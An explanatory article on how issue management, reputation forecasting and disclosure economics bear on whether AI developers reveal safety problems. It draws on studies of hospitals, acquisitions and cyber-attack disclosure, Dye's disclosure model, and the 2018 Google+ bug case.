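# Reputation and the disclosure of safety problems by AI developers

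## What reputation forecasting and issue management are

An AI developer sometimes finds a safety problem in its own product. Testers may discover that a model gives usable help with a weapon, or engineers may find a flaw that exposes customers' conversations. The company can tell the public about the problem, or tell only a regulator or the people affected. It can also make a quiet fix, which means correcting the problem without telling any of them, or leave the problem alone.

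When a company decides whether to disclose a safety problem, the danger to other people ought to weigh heavily. The likely effect on the company's reputation also matters, and large companies have had methods for estimating it for decades. Issue management is the practice of tracking problems that could become public controversies and choosing a response before they do. Reputation forecasting is the part of that work that estimates how the press, customers, staff and regulators will react if a fact about the company becomes known. *Issues Management and Public Policy*, a textbook chapter, uses the related term "issues forecasting" for predicting how important an emerging issue will become, and likens the exercise to fortune telling.

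### Origins

Howard Chase, a co-founder of the Public Relations Society of America, coined the term "issue management" in 1976, according to *Is issue management evolving or progressing towards extinction?* (Jaques, 2012). American executives at the time felt besieged by regulators and campaigners. Archie Boe, who ran the insurer Allstate, wrote of "an unprecedented battering of business". Chase wanted companies to help make public policy instead of reacting to it.

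The Public Affairs Council, a professional association, now defines issue management as covering reputation as well as public policy, according to Dougall's *Issues Management*, an overview for the Institute for Public Relations.

Practitioners dislike the suggestion that their work is concealment. The Issue Management Council, a professional body quoted in ISHN's *Managing Best Practices*, insists that it is not "spin or damage control". The sociologist Graham Knight argues, according to Dougall, that turning a "problem" into an "issue" already plays down what is wrong. The same procedure can lead a company to change its product or only to issue a press statement. McDonald's, anticipating pressure over waste, switched from plastic to paper packaging in 1990.

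### The steps

Chase's model had four steps: identify the issue, analyse it, weigh the options for change, and act. Later writers divided these into smaller steps, and most versions now have between five and ten.

Staff start by searching news, research, legislation and industry sources for anything that could become a controversy. An AI developer would also search users' complaints, outside researchers' posts and its own test results. Most of the issues found are not pursued. Robert Heath, a leading scholar of the field, proposed that a company should monitor an issue continuously only when journalists and other opinion leaders have begun to treat it as legitimate, it poses a measurable threat or opportunity to the company's markets or operations, and a group with some influence has taken it up. These conditions do not include how many people the problem could hurt.

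The next step is to rank the issues. Dougall's two main criteria are how likely an issue is to affect the organisation and how large the effect would be. The simplest calculation multiplies the probability that an issue becomes public by the damage to the company if it does. A reputation forecast estimates the damage and helps estimate the probability, since reporters and campaigners pursue some stories harder than others.

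Damage figures of this kind are not very reliable. In February 2026, a widely read memo about a hypothetical AI future unsettled the stock market. Shares in companies it mentioned, including DoorDash and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*, even though nobody had found a new fault in those companies' products.

Each issue then needs an owner. Jaques writes that the profession prefers specialists to own the process and business leaders to own the issues, though the Issue Management Council concedes that many organisations fall short of its standards. Jaques has also advised giving the lead to whoever has the authority to commit resources and "the most to lose if it goes bad". This makes sense if the aim is to get things fixed, but it also puts the decision about disclosure close to the person whose own record would suffer from disclosure.

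Dougall summarises the case of DaimlerChrysler, a carmaker that ran the whole sequence every week. Managers went through incoming intelligence on Monday and circulated a draft list of the most pressing issues to 175 people around the world. By midweek they had turned the replies into a briefing that named a lead manager. Senior management reviewed the briefing, and it went to the board on Friday.

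Communications staff prepare what the company will say before an issue attracts public attention. The USC Election Cybersecurity Initiative's *Crisis Communications Scenario Planning Grid* (2020) is a template for doing this. For each scenario, from product failure to damaging rumours, the user fills in the main messages, the people affected, the channels and a "draft holding statement". A holding statement is a short text that an organisation can release at once while it establishes the facts.

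The last decision is when to speak. Writers on the subject describe an issue as passing through early, emerging, current and crisis stages before it goes dormant, and a company has fewer options at each stage until the crisis has passed. This favors acting early, though that could equally mean changing the product or lobbying instead of publishing. Economists' models of disclosure cover the cases in which a company benefits more from staying silent.

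Afterwards the company evaluates the result, and the choice of measure matters. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association, an American trade body, had planned for mad cow disease for years before the first US case in 2003. Dougall presents its response as a success, citing the association's own figures, which show consumer confidence in American beef rising from 88% just before the case to 93% in 2005. It helped that inspectors had found only one infected animal, an import from Canada. Confidence and sales measure how the public feels about beef, and they would have looked the same whether or not the beef had become safer.

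### Managing the danger and managing the blame

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of this difference in a 2004 lecture. The main risk in an audit is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) argued that auditors had also come to attend to a secondary risk, financial and reputational loss to themselves. Power saw the same shift in government, medicine and teaching, and feared that people responsible for handling dangers on others' behalf were spending more and more of their effort on avoiding blame. Reputational risk here means this secondary risk where it concerns a company's standing.

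Power's main example is an oil storage unit called Brent Spar. In 1995 Shell planned to sink it at sea, after calculating that this would do the least environmental harm. Campaigners organised a boycott of Shell's petrol stations, which was strongest in Germany, and the company lost money. The option it had judged least harmful carried a very high reputational risk. Power concluded that an accountant's usual sense of which events are big enough to matter is unreliable where reputation is at stake, because the media and the courts can amplify a small event.

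The two rankings can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a developer knows of two faults in its chatbot. The first makes the model give wrong drug doses in rare conversations and will seriously injure about 20 people a year. Because the victims are scattered, the company estimates a 5% chance that anyone will trace the injuries to the chatbot, and a loss of $100 million if someone does. The second fault makes the model tell insulting jokes about a head of state. It injures nobody, but there is a 90% chance that reporters will notice, which would cost the company $10 million. The expected loss is $5 million from the wrong doses and $9 million from the jokes, so a team that ranks by reputation will deal with the jokes first.

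The company could reduce the $5 million expected loss by repairing the model or by making the injuries harder to trace, but only the repair would help patients. If the chance of discovery rose from 5% to 50%, the expected loss from the doses would be $50 million and both rankings would put them first. Whether the rankings agree therefore depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to find out. These outsiders could be journalists, regulators or independent evaluators, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, that test models or investigate incidents.

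Power raised the objection to this distinction that when a company's assets consist mostly of its good name, harm to its reputation is itself a primary risk, and managing it is entirely rational. Power accepted this for firms with valuable brands, but held that the problem persists inside them because individual employees still see personal blame as very damaging to themselves. Another defence of reputational thinking is that attention to outsiders can uncover real dangers. After an ice storm in the Carolinas in 2002, hundreds of people suffered carbon monoxide poisoning from generators and grills brought indoors. Dougall notes that Spanish-speaking immigrants were over-represented among them, and that the official warnings had gone out only in English. Better scanning of the utilities' customer base might have prevented some of those poisonings.

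Fear of blame can also lead organisations to report more. Power cited press predictions that British accountants and lawyers would flood the authorities with "defensive" reports under new money-laundering rules, and expected auditors' public reports to settle into standard, uninformative wording. An AI developer worried about blame might likewise publish a lot of uninformative material. Power's evidence is thin, however. The lecture illustrates its argument with examples but does not measure how much effort organisations divert from reducing danger to avoiding blame. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) later developed the idea, using English universities as an illustration.

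### Safety documents and the people who prepare them

AI developers report on safety mainly in three kinds of document. A system card, or model card, is released with a model and describes its abilities, the developer's tests and the safeguards. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers have sometimes changed these frameworks without announcing every change. A post-mortem is a company's written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Outsiders notice when a new model is released without a system card, but they may not notice a missing post-mortem because they may never learn that there was an incident.

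Drafts usually pass from the researchers who did the work to safety, policy, legal and communications staff. OpenAI's recruitment advertisements give some idea of how this works there. The *Safety Transparency Editor* would take charge of the editorial quality of the company's main safety documents, which includes judging "which details matter". The *Research Communications Manager, Safety* would work with research leaders and with policy, product, safety and legal staff, among others. The manager would identify "reputational, scientific, policy, or misinterpretation risks early" and prepare questions and answers for sensitive topics, which is close to a textbook description of issue management. The manager would also explain research without overstating its impact or "creating unnecessary alarm". Other teams handle crises. The *Communications Lead, Cyber* would advise senior leaders on reputation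 and on fast-moving security issues.

Marketing Brew, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that such hiring had become a trend among AI companies. It quoted from OpenAI's advertisement for a *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations*, a post on the team that investigates abuse of the company's models, with a salary of $288,000 to $425,000 plus equity. OpenAI wants the new hire to build reviews of the impact of safety work from existing reports, avoiding "unnecessary additional reporting burdens". The burden is most likely extra work for colleagues, though out of context the phrase can sound like reluctance to disclose. OpenAI also wants the person to convey where "uncertainty or important limitations remain" and to send public material through established review and approval, but the advertisement does not specify who decides when the reviewers disagree.

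The other two companies' advertisements are less directly related to safety findings. Cohere, a Canadian developer, wanted a senior manager for "policy narratives" to prepare messages on security, open-source models and copyright. Anthropic wanted a head of "GTM narrative" (go-to-market, or sales and marketing) to present the promise of "safe AI" to business customers. None of the three companies answered Marketing Brew's request for comment. In its advertisements, OpenAI describes the communications team's purpose as explaining its technology and its approach to safety "clearly and authentically".

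These advertisements show that the roles exist and, in OpenAI's case, that the company pays people to anticipate reputational risks in safety research. They are not evidence that anyone in such a role has suppressed, delayed or softened a finding.

### Ordinary reasons to withhold

A company may have good reasons to keep a safety problem private, at least for a time. If it announces a security flaw before fixing it, attackers learn of the flaw while users are still exposed. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help others make one. Incident reports can contain users' private conversations. Early test results are often wrong, and publishing them may frighten people needlessly. Lawyers may advise silence during a lawsuit or an investigation.

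Each of these reasons for silence has limits. The security reason no longer applies once users have the fix. Concern about misuse justifies withholding the method, but seldom the fact that the problem exists, and a company can usually protect privacy by removing names and details. Doubt about a result is a reason to repeat the test, and it becomes a weaker reason for silence with each repetition. Legal advice is the hardest reason to judge from outside because it can apply for years, companies rarely publish it, and lawyers' concerns about liability overlap with executives' concerns about press coverage. A company that promptly told a regulator, or published once the fix was out, acted consistently with these reasons. If it did neither, they explain less of its silence.

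### Three grades of evidence about motive

A company can stay silent out of caution or to protect its image, so a claim that reputation drove the decision needs evidence beyond the silence itself. Evidence of motive has three grades: documented, when internal records or sworn findings show the motive; alleged, when named or unnamed people assert it; and inferred, when it rests only on a pattern in public events.

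Suppose a developer releases a model in March and its system card in May. The motive for the delay is documented if a court publishes an email in which an executive asks to hold the card back until the launch coverage has died down. It is alleged if a former employee tells a newspaper that this was the reason, and the allegation is stronger if the employee is named and witnessed the decision. If only the two dates are known, the motive is inferred, and an understaffed testing team would explain the gap equally well. The grade applies only to the motive, so the delay itself may be undisputed even when the reason for it is a guess.

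## When a company gains by keeping a safety problem quiet

Most of the research on how organisations handle awkward information comes from outside AI. Management scholars have observed hospital billing offices and counted companies' press releases. Economists have measured how share prices respond to bad news and modelled when a company gains by staying silent.

### Heading off questions

Impression management is what an organisation does to shape how outsiders see it, before or after something goes wrong. Scholars had mostly studied the apologies and excuses that come afterwards. Elsbach, Sutton and Principe (1998), in *Averting Expected Challenges Through Anticipatory Impression Management*, studied how hospitals tried to prevent the complaints they expected about their bills. They read bills and letters, watched staff at work, and interviewed staff and patients at three large non-profit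 hospitals in one urban area. They began in 1994, about six months after a series of critical articles on hospital billing set off a surge of enquiries.

The hospitals used harsher tactics as patients persisted. The first letters were friendly, and one described billing the patient's insurer as a "courtesy". Bills imitated credit card statements, with enough technical detail to reassure patients but not enough for them to spot a suspicious charge. Staff also kept the prices of familiar items such as Tylenol close to shop prices.

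Patients who asked for an audit fared worse. *Hospitals Discourage Consumer Questioning of Bills Study Suggests* (1998), a summary by INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, quotes an employee whose job included keeping complaints from moving up the hierarchy: "I'm not allowed to give out administrators' phone numbers." Other staff warned that an audit could add charges to the bill, or that the hospital might call in a collection agency. Hospitals usually didn't need to carry out these threats.

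Elsbach and colleagues concluded that the tactics distracted or overwhelmed patients and stirred up emotions that made them examine the charges less carefully. The tactics didn't require any false statement about a bill, and staff used them largely at the customer service desk, far from the public relations office. If an AI developer's support staff treated users who reported a fault this way, the executives who decide on disclosure might never hear of it.

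This evidence about motive is unusually direct because staff described their own instructions. But the researchers set out to develop a theory from a few cases, and three hospitals in one city cannot show how common the practice is.

### Releasing other news at the same time

A company that cannot avoid an awkward announcement can release better news around the same time. Graffin, Haleblian and Kiley (2016), in *Ready, Aim, Acquire*, called this "impression offsetting" and tested for it in takeovers, because investors usually react badly when a company announces an acquisition. They studied 770 acquisitions between 1995 and 2009, each worth more than $100 million and involving two publicly traded companies.

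The researchers collected 4,969 press releases from the day before each acquisition announcement to the day after, and picked out the buyers' positive news that was unrelated to the deal. New products were the most common kind, followed by new customers. For comparison, they counted the same companies' positive news over a three-month period that ended a month before the deal. Buyers averaged 0.09 positive items per three days in that period and 0.52 in the three days around an announcement, an increase of 482%. Negative items fell by about 40%.

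The number of positive announcements varied widely around the average, and nearly three-quarters of the acquisitions had none. Companies near the top of published reputation rankings released about one more item than others, and buyers of unprofitable companies also released more. The researchers expected companies buying outside their own industry to release more too, but did not find this. There was also little sign of the common tactic of burying news at the end of the week, as companies announced only about 12% of the deals on a Friday.

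When a buyer released the typical amount of good news, about two items, its shares fell by 0.8% instead of 1.4%, a difference worth $246 million for the average company in the sample. If a company announces a new product and a takeover on the same day, its share price reflects both, and the product may be worth something, so the smaller fall does not show that investors were fooled about the acquisition.

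This study has only indirect evidence of motive. Companies may group announcements on one date because it suits their lawyers or their quarterly calendar, and 51 of the positive items were earnings reports. Graffin and two other colleagues found better evidence of intent in 2011, when they studied changes of chief executive. Companies released a mixture of good and bad news around the appointment, which made it hard to tell how the market had reacted to the new chief executive. Executives told the researchers that they did this to give the new chief executive time to be judged on merit.

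An AI developer could do something similar by publishing an unwelcome test result on the day it launches a product. Anyone who looked would still find the result, so offsetting is milder than concealment.

### Holding back bad news

Delay is harder to detect than offsetting, because outsiders usually cannot see what a company knew or when. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for it in share prices. If managers leak good news as it arrives but withhold bad news until too much has accumulated, investors will already know most of the good news when it is announced, and the price will barely move. The bad news will reach investors all at once, and the price will drop sharply. If managers treat both alike, the two reactions should be roughly equal in size.

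The researchers compared share price reactions to changes in dividends and to managers' earnings forecasts. Prices moved more on bad news than on good, and the researchers concluded that managers on average delay bad news. *The Effect of News*, an academic review of the paper, notes that the gap narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule against giving important information to favoured investors first. This fits the researchers' conclusion, since the rule made it harder to leak good news in private. According to the review, the researchers ruled out four competing explanations, but their method assumes that investors price news correctly, which later research on market sentiment gives reason to doubt.

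Computer break-ins allow a more direct test, because records often show when a company learned of the attack. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne describe how they sorted attacks on American public companies from 2010 to 2015 into those the company disclosed promptly and those it withheld until they came to light through others, including customers and sometimes the attackers. The hackers who stole 6.5 million encrypted passwords from LinkedIn, for instance, published them hoping that other hackers would help crack them.

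In the month after a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by 0.72% on average, compared with 3.56% when outsiders discovered an attack the company had not disclosed. Part of the difference could be punishment for the concealment, but the undisclosed attacks were also more serious, both by companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the kind of data taken, the number of records and the source of the breach.

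Companies usually said they had kept quiet because the attack was too small to matter to investors. The researchers suspect the real reason was fear of lawsuits, though their results complicate this. They treated being in the high-tech industry as a sign of high litigation risk, yet high-tech companies were more likely to disclose. A company can be sued after disclosing an attack or after being caught hiding one, and it has to guess which would be worse. The companies that stayed silent also had fewer financial analysts following them, which made discovery less likely, and weaker corporate governance.

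Nobody can count the attacks that never came to light. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post compares about 300 disclosures by public companies with the more than 20,000 breaches that Verizon, the telecoms company, reported in the American private sector over the same period. Many of those breaches must have happened at companies with no public shareholders to inform, so the comparison overstates the rate of concealment.

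### Why silence should fail

According to a well-known argument, now called unravelling, hiding bad news ought to be impossible. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Smith explains it with students' grades in his Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Suppose that students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that each student can show an employer a genuine transcript or show nothing. If only students with 3.8 or more show their transcripts, the employer will assume that the rest average 2.9. Every remaining student above 2.9 would then do better to show a transcript. Once they do, the students who are left average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 wants to show one too. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by showing a transcript, and the employer assumes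 that anyone who shows nothing has a 2.0.

The same reasoning would apply to a company with a safety test result. If outsiders know that the result exists, they will assume a silent company got the worst result, so every company with a better one will publish it even if no law requires it.

This works only if the company cannot fake the result, publishing costs nothing, and outsiders know the company has a result to publish, notice its silence, and think through what that silence implies.

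Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the cost of publishing is enough on its own to stop the unravelling. Suppose safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a company loses 0.1 on the same scale by publishing, perhaps because the details would help competitors. A company with quality 0.2 then does equally well whether it publishes or not. If it publishes, it gets credit for 0.2 but loses 0.1, which leaves 0.1. If it stays silent, outsiders credit it with the average quality of companies below 0.2, which is also 0.1. The worst fifth of companies therefore stay silent, even though everybody knows they have results.

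### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is a result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, they do so because outsiders often do not know whether a manager has anything to release, so a silent company may be hiding something or may have no evidence. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later article in the same tradition, describes sellers with bad information as "pooling" with sellers who have no information.

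A simple version of the model shows how much a company can hide this way. A company's safety quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability *q*, the company has no evidence about its quality and cannot prove that it has none. Otherwise, it knows its quality exactly and can publish the figure truthfully and free of charge. It wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. Outsiders know *q*, but not whether the company has evidence.

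A company with evidence publishes if its quality is higher than whatever outsiders assume about silent companies. Call that assumed figure *t*. For the outsiders to be right on average, *t* must equal the true average quality of the silent companies. These consist of

- companies with no evidence, which make up a share *q* of all companies and have an average quality of 1/2;
- companies with evidence of a quality below *t*, which make up a share (1 − *q*)*t* and have an average quality of *t*/2.

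Averaging over both gives

*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

which rearranges to (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0. The positive solution is

*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If one company in four has no evidence, *q* is 0.25 and *t* is 1/3. The other 75% have evidence, and a third of them fall below the threshold, so 25% of all companies hide bad evidence. If only one company in 25 has no evidence, *q* is 0.04, *t* falls to 1/6, and 16% of all companies hide bad evidence.

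| Chance that a company has no evidence (*q*) | Quality below which it hides the evidence (*t*) | Share of all companies hiding evidence | Share of silent companies hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 16% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 0.44 | 16% | 20% |

Suppose a company has tested its product and found a quality of 0.3. If outsiders think there is a 4% chance that it never ran the test (*q* = 0.04), they would rate it only 0.17 if it stayed silent, so it does better to publish. If they think the chance is 25%, they would rate it 0.33 if it stayed silent, so it does better to hide the result. A company can therefore gain by hiding more of its results when outsiders think it is less likely to have tested.

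The third column of the table falls again in the bottom rows only because so few companies there have any evidence to hide. Among those that do, the proportion hiding it keeps rising with *q* towards a half, but never goes higher, because a company with better than average results always gains by showing them.

Dye's model takes *q* as given, but a real company can influence it. An AI developer that publishes a list of the tests it runs on every model makes a missing result easy to notice, as long as it keeps to the list. One that never describes its testing leaves outsiders to guess whether a result exists. A developer could also skip a test whose result it might have to explain, and its silence would then be truthful. The model cannot represent that choice, which may harm users most, because nobody learns of the danger.

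Smith suggests a rough rule: when managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for withholding it. Dye's model fits better when outsiders cannot tell whether managers have it, as with a drug trial that may or may not have finished. AI developers can be in either position. When a company has said that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and then publishes no result, ignorance is a poor explanation, though a legitimate security risk from publishing may be a good one. When an engineer happens to notice a fault, outsiders have no reason to expect a report.

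Both models are too pessimistic about whether managers will disclose bad news. Smith notes that managers often do, and cites research by Jeremy Bertomeu and others finding that they disclose it more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. The models assume that a manager cares only about today's share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they speak late.

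### The chance of being found out

In Dye's model, nobody ever discovers what a silent company was hiding. A real company has to consider that somebody might, so when it decides whether to disclose a problem, it also has to predict how discovery would affect its reputation.

The following figures are invented for illustration. A company estimates that reporting a fault in its product would cost it 10 units through bad press and lost customers. If a journalist or an outside researcher exposed the fault first, the cost would be 40 units. The expected cost of silence is therefore 40 units multiplied by the chance of exposure. This is less than 10 units whenever the chance is below 25%, so a company that forecasts a 20% chance of exposure saves 2 units on average by saying nothing.

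The calculation leaves out harm to other people, which affects the result only if it makes the problem more likely to be exposed or changes one of the two costs. It also leaves out whether the problem gets fixed. A company that stays silent could fix it quietly or leave users at risk.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the cost of disclosure to the cost of exposure. If a regulator's fine for concealment raised the cost of exposure from 40 to 100, the company would gain from silence only if the chance of exposure were below 10%. If the cost of exposure stayed at 40, cutting the cost of disclosure from 10 to 4 would also lower the break-even point to 10%.

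The company may also misjudge the chance of exposure. If it estimates 20% when the true figure is 30%, it stays silent and loses 12 on average, instead of the 10 it would have lost by disclosing. An executive who hopes that nobody will notice can therefore harm the company as well as its customers.

In their research on break-ins, Amir, Levi and Livne estimated from share price falls that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened, and keep quiet below that level. This figure is not directly comparable to the 25% in the illustration, which is a forecast of exposure rather than a level of suspicion. It also comes from fitting a model to prices, and no manager is known to have applied such a rule. The estimate fits Dye's idea that companies speak when outsiders already suspect there is something to tell.

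### Companies that report their own failures

Disclosing its own safety problems may hurt a company less than executives fear. "Stealing thunder" means reporting your own failure before somebody else does. Experiments with mock jurors found that a defendant did better if the defence revealed damaging evidence before the prosecution could. Crisis communication researchers then tested the idea on companies.

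Fennis and Stroebe (2014), in *Softening the blow*, ran three such experiments. In the first, 65 Dutch students read a news article about a fictional drug company whose cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. Some read that the company had announced the problem at a press conference, while others read that an outside agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Among those told that the company had disclosed the problem, 59% ordered the check, compared with 13% of the others.

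The other two experiments also varied the company's past reputation. One concerned a chemical spill in the Rhine and the other an insurer that had rejected valid claims. Owning up improved people's opinion of companies with a poor reputation but did not change their opinion of companies with a good one. Fennis and Stroebe's explanation is that people expect a company to protect itself, and are most surprised by an admission when they already distrust the company.

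*Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) reports a later experiment with 273 Dutch participants, which covered both harmful products and moral failings. Owning up worked better than waiting for exposure when the crisis was a harmful product. When both organisations owned up, participants trusted a well-regarded one more than a badly regarded one. This need not contradict Fennis and Stroebe, because the well-regarded organisation probably started with more trust.

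*How to tell the crisis* (2025) examined companies that reported their own violations of the law. The effect of self-reporting depended on the company's record of social responsibility, and came about through changes in how serious the violation seemed and how angry people felt about it. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder, or disclosing one's own problem before others do, was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. AI developers may have trouble meeting this condition, because reporters and researchers who follow the industry know that communications staff help prepare safety documents, and are likely to read an admission with that in mind.

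These findings may not carry over to real decisions. The participants in the Fennis and Stroebe experiments were students who read one short text about a company that had never harmed them, and the experiments involved no threat of legal claims or regulatory scrutiny. The 46-point difference in orders for a free CD-ROM is striking, but it comes from 65 people and is weak evidence of what a large customer would do after a serious failure.

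The larger difficulty is that these experiments compare a company that discloses its own fault with one that somebody else exposes (the 10 and the 40 in the illustration). They omit the company whose fault never comes to light, which is the outcome a silent company hopes for. An executive could accept all these findings and still keep quiet if they thought exposure was unlikely enough.

Share prices fell less for companies that disclosed their own security breaches. This may partly have been a reward for candour, but the disclosed attacks were also less serious, so a company with a severe breach could not count on a similarly small fall if it announced it.

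Interviews suggest that many practitioners reason this way. *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice* reports conversations in 2015 with 25 Belgian crisis communicators, 12 in-house and 13 consultants. In theory, all 25 accepted the value of stealing thunder (disclosing a problem before others do), but many preferred to wait in practice. One consultant recommended drafting a statement, watching the press and social media, and releasing the statement only if the story appeared. The consultant said a company should "keep it in the family" if it could.

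They also had reasons besides image. Several pointed out that nobody knows enough in the first hours to give an accurate account, and that a later correction would look worse. One communication manager saw no reason to announce a defect in a product that had not yet reached the shops. Another said that a company has to own up if the crisis involves harm and the public ought to know about it. That manager, at least, considered harm to other people, which the simple calculation leaves out.

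About half of the consultants said they were often in conflict with their clients' lawyers, who feared an open statement would be used in court. The in-house managers were more positive about the lawyers and usually looked for a compromise. Consultants also found it hard to persuade senior managers, who tended to hope the problem would never become public or to insist that examples from other companies did not apply to theirs.

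These are communicators' accounts of their own behaviour, from one small country, with no records of actual cases to back them up. They still help explain why companies might ignore advice that the experiments support. The researchers observe that a company that waits for the first rumours before speaking has already lost the advantage of speaking first.

### Four ways to control what others know about a risk

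The models treat disclosure as a single choice about evidence that already exists. But a company also influences whether the evidence is produced, who sees it and whether anyone believes it. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) sorts these kinds of influence into four categories, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries.

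**Information generation** covers what research a company does and how. An AI developer might not test for a risk, or might choose a test too weak to reveal it. In Dye's model, the company would then truly have no evidence.

**Information visibility** covers who sees the results, inside and outside the company. The disclosure models describe this choice, but they assume that the company knows everything its employees know. In a large organisation, a test team may have a result that the executives approving a launch have never read.

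**Perceived credibility** concerns how people interpret evidence and how much they trust it. A developer might attack an outside researcher's methods, or present its own favourable test as more conclusive than it is. Unravelling depends on outsiders being able to trust disclosures, so it fails if they cannot tell a sound result from a merely flattering one.

**Information acknowledgment** is whether the company recognises the risk. The company might publish the data but decline to say that they show a danger, or describe a serious fault as an ordinary imperfection.

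The examples from AI development here are hypothetical. Ezell and Bucknall argue from the record of other industries and the incentives AI companies may have, and their categories are not evidence that any particular developer has done these things. Each of these practices also has an innocent counterpart. Companies cannot run every test, some outside research is poor, and a cautious scientist may hesitate to call an early result a danger.

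Ezell and Bucknall also list seven kinds of policy that might help:

- better scientific oversight;
- changes to the rules on liability and immunity;
- risk assessment by outsiders;
- limits on confidentiality;
- protection for people who report risks;
- wider legal privileges;
- compulsory experiments.

Several of these would affect quantities in the models. Protecting employees who speak up raises the chance of exposure, and changes to liability could alter either cost in the exposure sum. Wider legal privileges might make a company less afraid that its own investigation will be used against it in court.

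Requiring companies to run safety tests would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a problem. If the requirement cut the proportion of companies without evidence from 25% to 4%, the share of tested companies that hide their results would fall from a third to a sixth. That share would reach zero only if outsiders were certain that every company had run the tests.

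## Google+, Uber and Cruise: failures that were hidden or half reported

Outsiders seldom learn what a company's staff predicted before the company decided to keep a problem quiet. A shareholder lawsuit, a criminal trial and a law firm's investigation have given unusually full accounts of such decisions at three technology companies. Google said nothing for six months about a flaw in its social network, Google+. Uber, the ride-hailing company, paid hackers to keep quiet about their theft of its data. Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), gave regulators and reporters an incomplete account of a crash.

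### Google+

Google+ users could let an outside app read their own profile and the public parts of their friends' profiles. In March 2018 Google's engineers discovered and immediately patched a bug that also let apps read details that friends had shared with the user but had not made public. *Project Strobe* (Smith, 2018), Google's eventual announcement of the flaw, listed the exposed details as optional profile entries such as name, email address, occupation, gender and age. They did not include posts, messages or phone numbers.

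Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, which it said was to protect privacy. Engineers analysed the two weeks before the patch and estimated that the bug might have exposed up to 500,000 accounts, and that up to 438 apps might have used the faulty connection. But the bug dated from 2015, so those two weeks covered less than 2% of the time it was present. Nobody knows how many accounts it exposed over the full three years. Google found no evidence that any developer had misused the data, but two weeks of logs were unlikely to show misuse from 2016.

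The discovery came in the same month that news organisations reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had harvested data from Facebook profiles. Facebook's share price fell by 13%, a loss of about $75 billion in market value. Senator Chuck Grassley invited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to testify about his company's practices. Pichai declined, according to Grassley, on the ground that the Facebook affair did not involve Google.

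Around April, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo about the bug and other weaknesses they had found in Google+. Judge Sandra Ikuta's opinion in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) quotes parts of it from the shareholders' complaint. The staff predicted that disclosure would trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and bring Google "into the spotlight alongside or even instead of Facebook". They also thought it "almost guarantees" that Pichai would have to testify before Congress. Of the three cases, this is the clearest written forecast of how disclosure would affect a company's reputation, because it covers who would react, what comparison they would draw and what would happen to the chief executive. The quoted passages are all about consequences for Google, though the rest of the memo may have discussed the users.

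Accounts differ on how the memo influenced the decision. The shareholders, led by Rhode Island's public pension fund, alleged that Pichai read the memo in early April and approved a plan to conceal the flaw to avoid scrutiny and testimony. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that Pichai had been briefed on a plan not to notify users, and that the plan stemmed partly from fear of regulators and of damage to Google's reputation.

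Google gave a different explanation. Its privacy office had considered four things:

- what type of data was involved;
- whether Google could accurately identify the users to inform;
- whether there was any evidence of misuse;
- whether a developer or user could do anything in response.

Ben Smith wrote that the flaw met none of these thresholds. They are sensible tests for deciding whether to email individual people, but two of them were very hard to meet because Google's logs were too short to identify most of the affected users or detect old misuse. The tests also don't explain why Google made no public announcement at the time, since the one it made in October didn't require identifying anyone.

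Meanwhile Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its quarterly reports in April and July 2018 that there had been "no material changes" to its risks. Its previous annual report had warned that privacy concerns could damage its reputation "even if unfounded".

The Journal's story and Google's announcement both came out on 8 October 2018. The announcement was mainly about closing the consumer version of Google+ and tightening the rules for outside apps. It described the bug as part of explaining the closure, along with the figure that 90% of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds, but it did not mention the memo.

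Alphabet's shares fell by $11.91 that day, $10.75 the next and $53.01 the day after. The whole American stock market dropped sharply on the third day, which probably explains much of that day's fall. Senators from both parties wrote to demand explanations or an investigation. In December Google announced another Google+ bug, which had exposed data from 52.5 million accounts, and brought the closure forward by four months. By then reporters and senators were watching the product, so hiding a second bug would have been much riskier.

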